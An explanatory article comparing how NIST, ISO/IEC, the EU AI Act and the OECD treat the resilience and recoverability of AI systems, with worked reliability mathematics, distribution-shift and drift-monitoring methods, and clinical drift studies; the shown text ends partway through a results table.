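# Reliability, maintainability and recoverability of AI systems under unexpected adverse events

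## What the criterion requires and how its parts are measured

Reliability is how long a technical system works before it fails, maintainability is how easily people can find and fix the fault, and recoverability is how well the system returns to a good state afterwards. The terms are older than AI and come from dependability engineering, which developed around telephone exchanges, aircraft, power stations and early computers, where operators had to decide how much spare equipment to buy and how many repair crews to keep on call.

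An AI system has all the old reliability problems, because it runs on servers that crash and networks that drop out. Its model (the part that learned its behaviour from data) can also start giving worse answers without any fault in the machinery, because the world no longer resembles that data. Telephone exchanges mostly did not have this problem.

Adverse events include deliberate attacks, but they are often ordinary events that involve no attacker. A data centre loses power. A hospital buys a new scanner, and its images look slightly different from those the diagnostic model was trained on. A company that rents a language model over the internet finds that the supplier has changed the version. Someone releases an update with a mistake in it.

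### Two tests under one heading

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that describes all seven, gives two different definitions of resilience a paragraph apart.

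Under the first definition, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The later definition shifts the focus from behaviour during the disruption to recovery afterwards, defining resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event".

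A system can pass either test and fail the other. A delivery robot that pulls over to the kerb and stops when its camera fails has degraded gracefully, but if it then sits there for six hours until a technician arrives, it has recovered badly. A chatbot that crashes at every server fault but is back forty seconds later degrades badly and recovers well. The first test probably matters more for a machine that moves among people, and the second for a customer-service chatbot. NIST does not rank the two tests or set numbers for them. It leaves the choice of metrics, and of the threshold for each, to human judgment in the particular case.

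NIST's wording leaves the scope of this criterion unclear. It says security "includes resilience" and adds protection against attacks, yet its definition of resilience also covers accidents, which security in the usual sense does not. The concerns it names under this heading are all attacks: adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model), poisoned training data, and the theft of models or data. A reader who took these examples as the full scope would budget only for attacks and overlook events like the new scanner.

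NIST places reliability under a different characteristic, "valid and reliable", which it draws as the base for the others. That characteristic also covers robustness, which NIST describes as including behaviour that minimises harm to people in an unexpected setting. This is hard to distinguish from graceful degradation. The ability to shut down or modify a system, or to have a person intervene, comes under "safe". The full requirement is therefore split across three characteristics.

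None of them includes maintainability. This is a gap, because the return to normal function depends on it. Unless a system can restart itself into a good state, people have to work out what went wrong, change something, and check that the change worked before they put the system back into use. An organisation that cannot do this quickly will not pass NIST's recovery test, however robust its servers are.

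### Where maintainability and recoverability come from

NIST took much of its language from technical standards written jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It took its definitions of reliability and robustness from their 2022 vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723), and adapted its first definition of resilience from the same document. The vocabulary covers information technology in general, including AI.

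TS 5723 also has two definitions of resilience. The one for systems covers maintaining functions and structure under change and degrading gracefully when necessary, but doesn't mention recovery. NIST's version adds the word "safely" and the part about withstanding adverse events. The definition for governance, which came from a standard on sustainable buildings, includes the ability to "quickly recover from a potentially disruptive event". Neither maintainability nor recoverability is on the vocabulary's list of characteristics. Maintenance appears only in a note to the definition of reliability, as one of the "given conditions" that affect an item's reliability.

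ISO/IEC defines a system as reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure", over a stated interval and under stated conditions. Each part must be specified before the definition can be applied, starting with what the system is required to do. The interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and the accompanying note requires the unit to be stated. The natural unit is the mile for a robotaxi and perhaps the request for a hosted model. The conditions include stress levels and the environment, so a reliability figure from a dry summer does not guarantee the same reliability in January.

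The missing words appear in another family of ISO/IEC standards, the quality models, which are structured checklists of properties that software can have. The general one is ISO/IEC 25010, and ISO/IEC 25059 extends it to AI systems. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a short guide from a software-architecture project, gives the 25010 definition of maintainability as the effectiveness and efficiency with which the intended maintainers can modify a system. Because the definition specifies the intended maintainers, a system that only its original author can repair does not qualify.

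ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), the draft second edition of 25059, divides reliability into faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness, which was added for AI. Maintainability is a separate category that includes how easily people can analyse and modify a system. The draft places fail-safe behaviour under safety and adds "intervenability" under security, meaning the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm.

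The draft of 25059 defines robustness as how well an AI system maintains its functional correctness under "any circumstances". TS 5723 adapts an older definition that also said "any", changing the phrase to "a variety of circumstances". The change is an improvement because nobody can test a system under every possible circumstance, and a requirement that nobody can test is of little use to a buyer or a regulator. With "a variety", the developer at least has to list the circumstances.

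ISO/IEC 25059 notes under functional correctness that AI systems, especially those that use machine learning, do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. One wrong answer from a calculator is a failure, but an image classifier that is right 95% of the time under good conditions is expected to give some wrong answers. Evaluators therefore have to define a failure of an AI system before they can count failures, typically as a drop below a stated level over a stated period, such as under 90% correct on a day's sample. Two teams that use different thresholds can honestly report very different reliability for the same model.

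### European law and the OECD principle

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems are those in listed uses, such as hiring or biometric identification, and those that form part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly from interaction with people or other systems.

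The means are mostly optional. Robustness "may" come from technical redundancy (spare components that take over), which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, is more concrete. The version in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* gives the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This duty has no real counterpart in NIST's text on resilience.

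By NIST's two tests, Article 15 is fairly strong on withstanding adverse events but contains little on recovering from them. Its only language resembling recovery concerns attacks, which the measures should, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for". It has no equivalent for ordinary malfunctions, and it does not require providers to set recovery times for them, as EU rules require banks to do for their critical functions. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but nothing in the article requires them to declare how often it fails or how long it takes to restore. National guidance may fill some of these gaps. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has written a robustness guide with sections on redundancy and backup plans and on the types of degradation that affect systems that continue to learn.

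The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Its principle on robustness, security and safety calls for AI systems to function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should have ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that shows undesired behaviour. By including repair, the OECD principle comes closer to maintainability than either NIST's chapter or Article 15 does.

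### Where each text stands

The European duties do not yet apply because a new law has postponed them. The high-risk rules for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards, and the national bodies that would check compliance, were running late.

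The same regulation narrows the scope somewhat. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes components for convenience or performance optimisation. Machinery, including many industrial robots, will instead fall under the machinery rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some systems will therefore run for years with no obligation under Article 15.

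In the United States, NIST is revising the 2023 framework, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview confirms. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* summary of 30 September 2026 lists a new evaluation framework, open for public comment, but no revised risk framework. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September directed the agency to use that term, so the revision may well come out under it.)

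NIST has also started on a version for critical infrastructure such as power and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out the plan and names graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. Its examples include plant-monitoring systems that operators watch for changes outside "verified regions of validity", and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully while alerting human supervisors. The note is closer to an engineering specification than anything in the 2023 chapter, but so far it is a two-page statement of intent.

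NIST may issue guidance on recovering from AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to adapt its standard incident-response guide, possibly in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and one for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The split would correct an imbalance in the 2023 text, whose examples are all attacks.

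| Text | Withstand or degrade safely | Return to normal | Maintainability | Force and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Absent | Voluntary; NIST is revising it |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Yes | Only in the governance definition | Only as a condition of reliability | Vocabulary, in its 2022 edition |
| ISO/IEC 25059, draft | Fault tolerance, robustness, fail-safe | Recoverability | A heading of its own | Voluntary; arc42 lists a final draft that will replace the 2023 edition |
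| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes; backup and fail-safe plans optional | For attacks only | Absent | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| OECD principle | Yes | Implied by repair | Repair and override | Non-binding, in its 2024 version |

### A working vocabulary

None of these texts defines every term an engineer needs. The definitions below follow the standards where they are usable and ordinary engineering practice elsewhere.

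| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | A warehouse robot completes a ten-hour shift |
| Robustness | The ability to keep the level of performance under a variety of circumstances | A speech recogniser works about as well in a noisy kitchen |
| Resilience | The ability to keep essential functions through disruption, degrade gracefully where necessary, and recover | A triage tool loses one data feed, flags urgent cases anyway, and is complete again by evening |
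| Maintainability | How easily and safely people can diagnose, correct, update and re-verify a system | An engineer traces a bad answer to one data source and retests the fix the same day |
| Recoverability | The ability to return to a known good state after a failure, within an acceptable time and with an acceptable loss | A service is back in ten minutes and has lost one minute of records |
| Graceful degradation | A planned loss of some function that keeps the rest working and the system safe | A car with a dirty sensor slows down |
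| Silent degradation | A system keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse | A fraud filter misses a new kind of fraud |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use | The new hospital scanner |
| Operational design domain | The stated conditions (places, weather, tasks, users) in which a system is meant to work | One city's streets, without snow |
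| Fallback | Whatever takes over when the AI component is no longer dependable: a simpler controller, a person, another model or a safe stop | A call passes from the chatbot to a clerk |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version of a model, a configuration or stored data | Last week's model goes back into service |

Of these terms, people most often confuse robustness and resilience. A robust system performs almost normally during a disturbance, while a resilient one may degrade badly but keeps its essential functions running and recovers. Distribution shift can cause silent degradation, but a model may cope with the new data, and silent degradation can have other causes, such as a faulty update.

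### Reliability as a probability

Once somebody has defined failure, reliability becomes a probability attached to a duration. Write R(t) for the probability that a system which starts at time zero is still working, without a failure so far, at time t. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate λ. In any short interval dt, a system that is still working fails with probability λdt, so R shrinks at the rate dR/dt = −λR. The solution is

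R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean operating time between failures, or MTBF, is 1/λ.

If a service has an MTBF of 720 hours, about a month, then λ is 1/720 per hour. The chance that it runs without a failure is exp(−24/720), or 96.7%, for a day, 79% for a week, and only 37% for the full 720 hours, so it will probably fail at least once within a period as long as its MTBF.

A constant failure rate implies that a system that has been running for 700 hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first. This is a decent approximation for random hardware faults in a large cluster of servers, but often a bad one for a learned model.

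One reason a model's failure rate may not be constant is that the world can drift away from its training data. If the drift is steady, the risk of failure rises with the time since training. Engineers commonly describe such changes in risk with the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of surviving to time t without failure is R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the time scale and β the shape. The failure rate is constant when β = 1 and rises with age when β is above 1. When β is below 1, it falls with age, so most failures come early. If two AI systems both fail after 90 days on average, one with a constant failure rate and the other with β = 4, the first has a 28% chance of failing in the first 30 days and the second has a chance under 1%. If both are still working on day 90, the chance of failure in the next ten days is about 11% for the first and 30% for the second.

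Replacing a working model with a fresh equivalent does not lower the failure rate if that rate is constant, because the old model is statistically as good as new. But if the failure rate rises as the model ages, retraining on day 60 avoids most of the failures. A team that assumes a constant rate because the formula is easy is therefore also assuming, without noticing, that scheduled retraining has no benefit.

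Each new release introduces new bugs, so failures cluster in the days after it and become less frequent as engineers fix them. A service that releases an update every two weeks may never reach the stable middle period in which assuming a constant failure rate would be reasonable.

Software failures are not really random, because a model with a given flaw tends to fail on the same kind of input every time. The failure rate λ therefore depends on both the model and its inputs, and it changes when the inputs change even if the model stays the same. Copies of a model also share its flaws. If two servers each have a 1% chance of a hardware fault on a given day, and the faults are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01%. But two copies of one model that receive the same strange input will very likely fail together, so if each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail stays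 near 1%. Redundancy in the AI Act's sense does little against this sort of failure unless the backup works in a different way.

Reliability is hardest to measure under unexpected adverse events, which are the subject of NIST's criterion. An estimate of λ holds for the conditions under which the data were collected, and an unexpected adverse event falls outside those conditions almost by definition. Even within them, establishing a low failure rate is statistically difficult because it takes a great deal of failure-free operation.

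### Availability and the time to restore

R(t) covers only the stretch up to the first failure. For a service that fails and comes back many times, the usual measure is availability, the long-run share of time during which it works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTTR is the mean time to restore correct service after a failure. The formula requires weaker assumptions than the exponential one. Its averages must stay stable over many cycles of failure and repair, but the failure rate need not be constant.

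Systems that differ in how often they fail and how long they take to restore can have similar availability. A system that fails once a year and takes a day to restore has about the same availability as one that fails every month and takes two hours. For a power station's control room, these are very different systems, but a buyer who looks only at availability cannot tell them apart.

MTTR hides a good deal of structure, and it helps to split it up:

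MTTR = detection + diagnosis + repair + verification

Detection runs from the moment service goes wrong until a person notices or an alarm goes off. Diagnosis finds the cause. Repair makes a change to fix it, such as a restart, a rollback or a newly trained model. Verification checks that the change worked and broke nothing else. When a server crashes, an alarm goes off within a minute or so, and diagnosis and repair take up most of the recovery time. Verification is also quick, since a server that answers again is probably fine. When a model's answers get worse, detection can take longer than the other three stages combined, and verification needs a fresh set of cases with known right answers.

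Some teams read the R in MTTR as "repair" and start the clock when an engineer opens a ticket. This makes little difference for crashes, but if a fault goes unnoticed for a week, the measurement leaves out that week.

### Resilience loss

Availability allows a system two states, working and not working. Graceful degradation is all about the states in between, so it needs a measure that allows for partial performance. Earthquake engineers devised one in the early 2000s to compare how cities and hospitals come back after a quake. Let Q₀(t) be the normal level of performance at time t and Q(t) the actual level. The resilience loss is the area between the two curves, from the start of the disturbance to the return to normal:

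L = ∫ [Q₀(t) − Q(t)] dt

A graph of performance over time during an adverse event often looks like a triangle pointing down, because performance drops sharply and then climbs back. Robustness makes the triangle shallower and fast recovery makes it narrower, so the graph shows both of NIST's tests.

If a document-processing service drops to 60% of its normal throughput for ten hours, the loss is 0.4 × 10, or four hours' worth of full service. A complete four-hour outage has the same area, although most hospitals would prefer the slowdown. A more serious defect is that the area can favor unsafe behavior. A robotaxi that stops in heavy fog loses all of its performance as a taxi, while one that drives on at normal speed loses none until it crashes. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing responses that are already safe, or when Q counts safety as part of performance.

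### A service that is up and wrong

In a hypothetical but not extreme case, a company runs a service that sorts incoming insurance claims with a learned model. The service crashes once every 720 hours of operation on average, and engineers restore it in one hour. Its availability is 720/721, or 99.86%, which means about twelve hours of downtime a year.

Separately from the crashes, the claims change enough after every 90 good days that the model's sorting falls below the level the company requires. It takes 7 days for anyone to notice and 1 day to install a corrected model, and then the cycle repeats. The model therefore meets the required level on 90 of every 98 days, or 91.8% of the time. Crashes also interrupt the good days. Assuming they occur at the same rate throughout, the service is both up and correct for 0.918 × 0.9986 = 91.7% of the time, or about 92%.

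So the company can truthfully report 99.86% uptime for a service that works correctly about 92% of the time. In a year, the service is down for twelve hours because of crashes and sorts badly for about thirty days.

Uptime cannot show this because the monitoring program that measures it checks only that the service replies to a request every minute or so, quickly enough and in the right format. During the eight bad days every reply passes. Each claim gets a category in 200 milliseconds, but the category is wrong more often than it should be. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines availability as being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity", and on a plain reading, a service that promptly gives bad answers meets that definition. The ISO/IEC definition of reliability covers this case with the words "perform as required", but only if the company wrote a level of correctness into its requirements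 and then checks it.

Some changes to the service help a great deal more than others.

| Change | Reported uptime | Up and correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.86% | 91.7% |
| Half as many crashes | 99.93% | 91.8% |
| Corrected model in 1 hour instead of 1 day | 99.86% | 92.6% |
| Bad sorting noticed in 1 day instead of 7 | 99.86% | 97.7% |
| Both of the changes to the model's recovery | 99.86% | 98.7% |

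Halving the crashes is the only change that improves the reported number, but it helps customers least. A manager whose bonus depends on uptime would choose it anyway. Faster repair alone gains less than a percentage point, because the wait before repair starts is much longer than the repair itself. If the company counts repair time from when the ticket is opened, the model appears to work properly for 90 of every 91 days, or 98.9% of the time, when the true share is 91.8%.

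This arithmetic counts all eight days as lost, although the model presumably still sorted most claims correctly during them. Resilience loss accounts for this by multiplying the drop in accuracy by how long it lasts. If the model normally gets 95% of claims right and falls to 80% during those eight days, the loss per cycle is 15 percentage points for 8 days, or 120 point-days. The crashes in the same 98 days add up to a little over three hours at a loss of 95 points, or about 13 point-days. The silent fault still causes roughly nine times as much loss. Even a drop of less than two points, if it lasted the eight days, would cause as much loss as all the crashes.

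That comparison favors the model because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. When the service is down, a clerk knows it and sorts the claims by hand or waits. But if the model sends a claim to the wrong desk, someone acts on it, and these errors accumulate in the company's records until somebody finds them. Restoring the model does not correct those records, so recovery actually continues past the eighth day.

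Most of the gain in the table comes from shortening the seven days of detection, but the company lacks the information to detect errors quickly. To know that a category is wrong, it needs the correct one, which it may not have until a human adjuster closes the claim weeks later. Until then it has to rely on hand-checked samples or on indirect signs from tools such as drift detectors, which compare incoming data with the model's training data.

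## Withstanding and detecting change in the environment

A better monitor would shorten the seven days in which the insurance company's errors went unnoticed, and a model that stayed more accurate on the changed claims would make fewer errors. How well either works depends on what has changed.

### Three types of shift

A supervised model learns from pairs of an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and the right answer y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Let p(x, y) be the probability distribution of the training pairs and q(x, y) the distribution of the pairs the model encounters in use. Under distribution shift, p and q differ. Since p(x, y) equals both p(x)·p(y|x) and p(y)·p(x|y), the difference can be in one or more of these factors. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, distinguishes three types of shift.

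Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. The review's example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, for whom the same signs still indicate the same diagnosis. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia is more common in winter, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same all year. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) itself. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, some images that used to count as cases no longer do, but a model trained on the old definition still labels them as pneumonia.

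Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong without worsening its ranking of patients from most to least likely to have a disease. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the model correctly gives a certain image a 50% probability. The prior odds were 1 to 9 and the final odds are 1 to 1, so the image multiplies the odds by 9. In a winter when 20% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the same image should have odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. The model still gives it 50%, and its probabilities for other patients are also too low.

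Actual events rarely keep to one type. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how many of them had pneumonia, and what the diagnosis was.

### Reweighting old data

Under pure covariate shift, a team can in principle estimate a model's error on new data without a single new label. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when the model f answers f(x) and the truth is y, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk R is the average loss, and

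R_q(f) = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] dy dx

= E_p[ (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The first line uses the assumption that p(y|x) is the same in the old and new data. The second multiplies and divides by p(x). So the risk on the new data is the average loss on the old data, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as common such cases are in the new data as in the old.

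A hypothetical diagnostic model has an error rate of 4% on elderly patients and 10% on younger adults. In the old data, 80% of patients are elderly, so the overall error is 5.2%. At a new hospital, 30% are elderly. Weighting each elderly case in the old data by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each younger case by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 gives an average error of 8.2%, which is the error the new hospital should expect.

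Now suppose that a tenth of the new patients are children, the old data contains no children, and the other nine tenths are split as before. For children p(x) is zero, so the second line of the derivation divides by zero. With no old cases of children to weight, the weighted sum covers only the adults and comes to 7.4%. The true error could be anything from 7.4% to 17.4%, depending on how the model does on children, and the old data can't narrow that range.

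Reweighting works little better with a few examples of a condition than with none. If only one of 1,000 old cases were a child, that child would get a weight of 100, and the accuracy estimate for the whole hospital would change by ten percentage points depending on whether the model was right about that one patient. Reweighting therefore works when familiar conditions occur in new proportions, but most unexpected adverse events are not of this kind.

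### Training on varied data

The obvious remedy is to train on data from more conditions, so that p(x) is above zero for more inputs. A developer can collect data from more hospitals, cities and seasons, which is expensive, or make altered copies of existing examples, which is much cheaper. The second method, augmentation, blurs, darkens or adds noise to a labelled image, keeps the label, and trains the model on both versions. The alteration must leave the right answer unchanged, so flipping images left to right is suitable for photographs of cats but not for chest X-rays, where it puts the heart on the wrong side.

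Augmentation covers only the conditions that developers anticipate. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark in 2019 to test how models handle other conditions. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five strengths to a standard set of test photographs, and developers are not supposed to train on those corruptions. The WILDS benchmark followed in 2021 with naturally occurring shifts, such as differences between tissue slides from different hospitals.

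Real data from more places seem to help. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. They measured the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who does not by risk of death (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Training on all seven hospitals rather than on one type of hospital raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. The gain at community hospitals is far from certain because its standard deviation was also 0.04.

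Special training methods have had less consistent results. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which several state-of-the-art methods failed to improve predictions of hospital deaths at hospitals outside the training data. Some newer methods aim instead to maintain performance over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes one of them, ADAPT, which its developers trained on records from one US health system and tested on another's. Two years after training, ADAPT's performance had fallen by 2.64%, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on a single year of data.

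Another method in that comparison, Maximin, optimises for the worst case, and its performance fell by only 1.77% in eight years. But it had the lowest worst-case performance when new, with an AUROC of 0.731. A buyer who compares models only by how slowly they decline might therefore choose one that was weaker from the start.

### Adapting a model while it runs

Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, on data that have no labels. It relies on a component of many image networks, batch normalisation, which rescales each internal channel of the network:

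output = γ · (input − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned in training. An ordinary deployed model uses the μ and σ of its training images. In fog, the channel values change, the old μ and σ no longer match them, and the error passes to every later layer.

The mildest form of adaptation recomputes only μ and σ, using the latest batch of images. TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts γ and β. It has no labels to learn from, so it uses the model's own uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the model gives each class c a probability p_c for an image, the entropy is −Σ p_c log p_c, which is large when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all of the probability. TENT takes one small gradient step per batch to lower the average entropy. The reasoning is that models are usually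 less certain on corrupted images, so a change that makes their predictions more certain should also make them more accurate.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions at five severities give 75 conditions, each with 10,000 images, and every method received the same batches of 200. TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 percentage points. At the highest severity, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. Recomputing μ and σ alone raised average accuracy by 12.17 points, so nearly all of TENT's gain came from this step, which involves no learning.

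Both methods lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mainly mild changes in brightness, fog and contrast, where the unmodified model was already right at least 90% of the time. Deployed systems operate mostly in conditions where little is wrong, so adaptation can lower their accuracy in ordinary use.

A model can also minimise TENT's signal while classifying images wrongly. If it puts every image in the class "truck" with probability 1, its entropy is zero, the best possible score, even when some of the images show cats. Once the model begins to favour one class, each further step can strengthen the tendency until it gives the same answer for every image, which researchers call collapse. The danger is greater with small batches, or batches in which one class dominates, because μ, σ and the entropy then reflect the content of the images more than the weather.

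Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a run of 256 batches without a reset. This is somewhat reassuring, but a camera that fills a batch every ten seconds produces 256 batches in under an hour, and its images of a single street vary much less than a benchmark's. Among later methods, SAR guards against collapse by restoring the model when the entropy falls suspiciously low, and CoTTA does so by repeatedly resetting a random part of the parameters to their original values.

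No label-free method can correct concept shift, since the inputs contain no sign that the right answers have changed. Entropy minimisation methods such as TENT also interfere with monitoring, because many monitors treat falling confidence as a warning and these methods raise confidence whether or not the answers are right.

### Monitoring the inputs

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, from a period when the model worked well, with a recent one. For a single number such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For images, engineers first reduce each one to a list of features and then often use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

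MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

The function k measures similarity, x and x′ come from the reference sample, and z and z′ come from the recent one. If both samples come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is large, the software pools the two samples and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a value at least as high, and a p-value below 0.05 usually raises an alarm.

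Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old data from new. If it does much better than guessing, the data have shifted. Many companies use an even simpler measure, the population stability index. It sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (q_i − p_i)·ln(q_i/p_i), where p_i and q_i are the old and new shares in bin i. A shift from an even split between two bins to 70/30 gives 0.17. By convention, this is a moderate shift, and a value above 0.25 is severe.

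These tests need a lot of data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) raised the share of male patients in a set of chest X-rays and ran an MMD test on samples of different sizes. The test detected an increase of 40% with 4,000 images, but never came close to detecting a change with 500. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 X-rays in a few days, but a small one may need months.

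Testing many features causes false alarms. A model with 48 inputs, each tested daily at the 0.05 level, will average more than two a day. In a very large sample, even differences too small to matter are statistically significant.

An out-of-distribution score is computed for each input separately, so a system can use it to catch an unfamiliar input before passing on the model's answer. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability. A low value is only weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because neural networks can also assign very high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Distance scores measure how far the model's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, scales the distance in each direction by the spread of the training data's features in that direction.

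Any detection score needs a threshold, which is hard to set when the events are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, ten of them truly strange, and the threshold catches nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the ordinary inputs. The service would then produce about 509 flags a day, fewer than 2% of them genuine. That may be tolerable if each flag only slows the system down or switches it to a safer mode, but a person who has to review every flag will soon stop reading them.

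### Monitoring the errors

The most direct evidence that a model has got worse is a count of its errors. Weekly averages are a poor way to track errors because short windows give noisy results and long windows delay detection. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a sequential test that factories have used since the 1950s, updates with every case. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists clinical AI projects that have adopted CUSUM to monitor both errors and unusual inputs.

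Let e_t be 1 if the model got case t wrong and 0 if it got it right. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and k an allowance, usually half of the rise worth catching. Starting from zero, the running sum is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − k)

and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose the normal error rate is 2%, the team wants to catch a rise to 5%, the allowance is 1.5 points and the threshold is 3. Each error then adds 0.965 to the sum and each correct answer takes off 0.035. At the normal rate the sum drifts downward by 0.015 per case on average, and since it cannot go below zero it hovers there. At 5% it climbs by 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015 per case and reaches 3 after about 200 labelled cases. (A fuller calculation that allows for lucky clusters of errors gives an average nearer 150.)

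At 100 cases a day, 200 cases take two days. If the right answers arrive 30 days late, the alarm comes 32 days after the model got worse. By then the model has handled 3,200 cases and made about 96 more errors than it should have.

The test also gives false alarms. At the normal error rate of 2%, four errors within 28 cases are enough to push the sum from zero past 3. Such clusters, and longer ones with the same effect, occur by chance about once every 1,900 cases, or every 19 days. On average, a team using this setting would have a false alarm to investigate sooner than the test would report a real fault.

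| Threshold | Labelled cases to a true alarm | Days to a true alarm, with labels 30 days late | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 32 | 1,900 cases, or 19 days |
| 4.5 | 300 | 33 | 10,300 cases, or about 3½ months |
| 6 | 400 | 34 | 52,000 cases, or about 17 months |

The time to a true alarm grows in proportion to the threshold, while the interval between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. Doubling the threshold here nearly eliminates false alarms and adds only two days to a 32-day delay, most of which is spent waiting for labels, so the change is worthwhile. If labels arrived at once, the same change would double the delay from two days to four, and a hospital might reasonably refuse it.

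The table also shows that no setting of the test does much to shorten the 30-day delay. Getting labels faster helps more, because if experts check 20 random cases a day on the day they come in, they collect 200 in ten days, less than a third of the original wait. A rise to only 3% would leave the sum drifting downward, so this test would probably miss it for a long time.

### Drift in clinical models

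Most published evidence on drift comes from medicine, because hospitals keep long records and eventually learn what happened to the patient. A widely cited figure is that 91% of models degrade over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces it to an experiment on 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, and warns against reading it as the share of clinical tools that will get worse.

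Studies of models in actual use are rarer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while the models and their thresholds stayed unchanged. He measured AUROC and calibration, which is how well stated risks match real frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the model's risks are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, ignoring any overall shift, a stated risk of 90% means about 83%, and a stated risk of 10% means about 17%.

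| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
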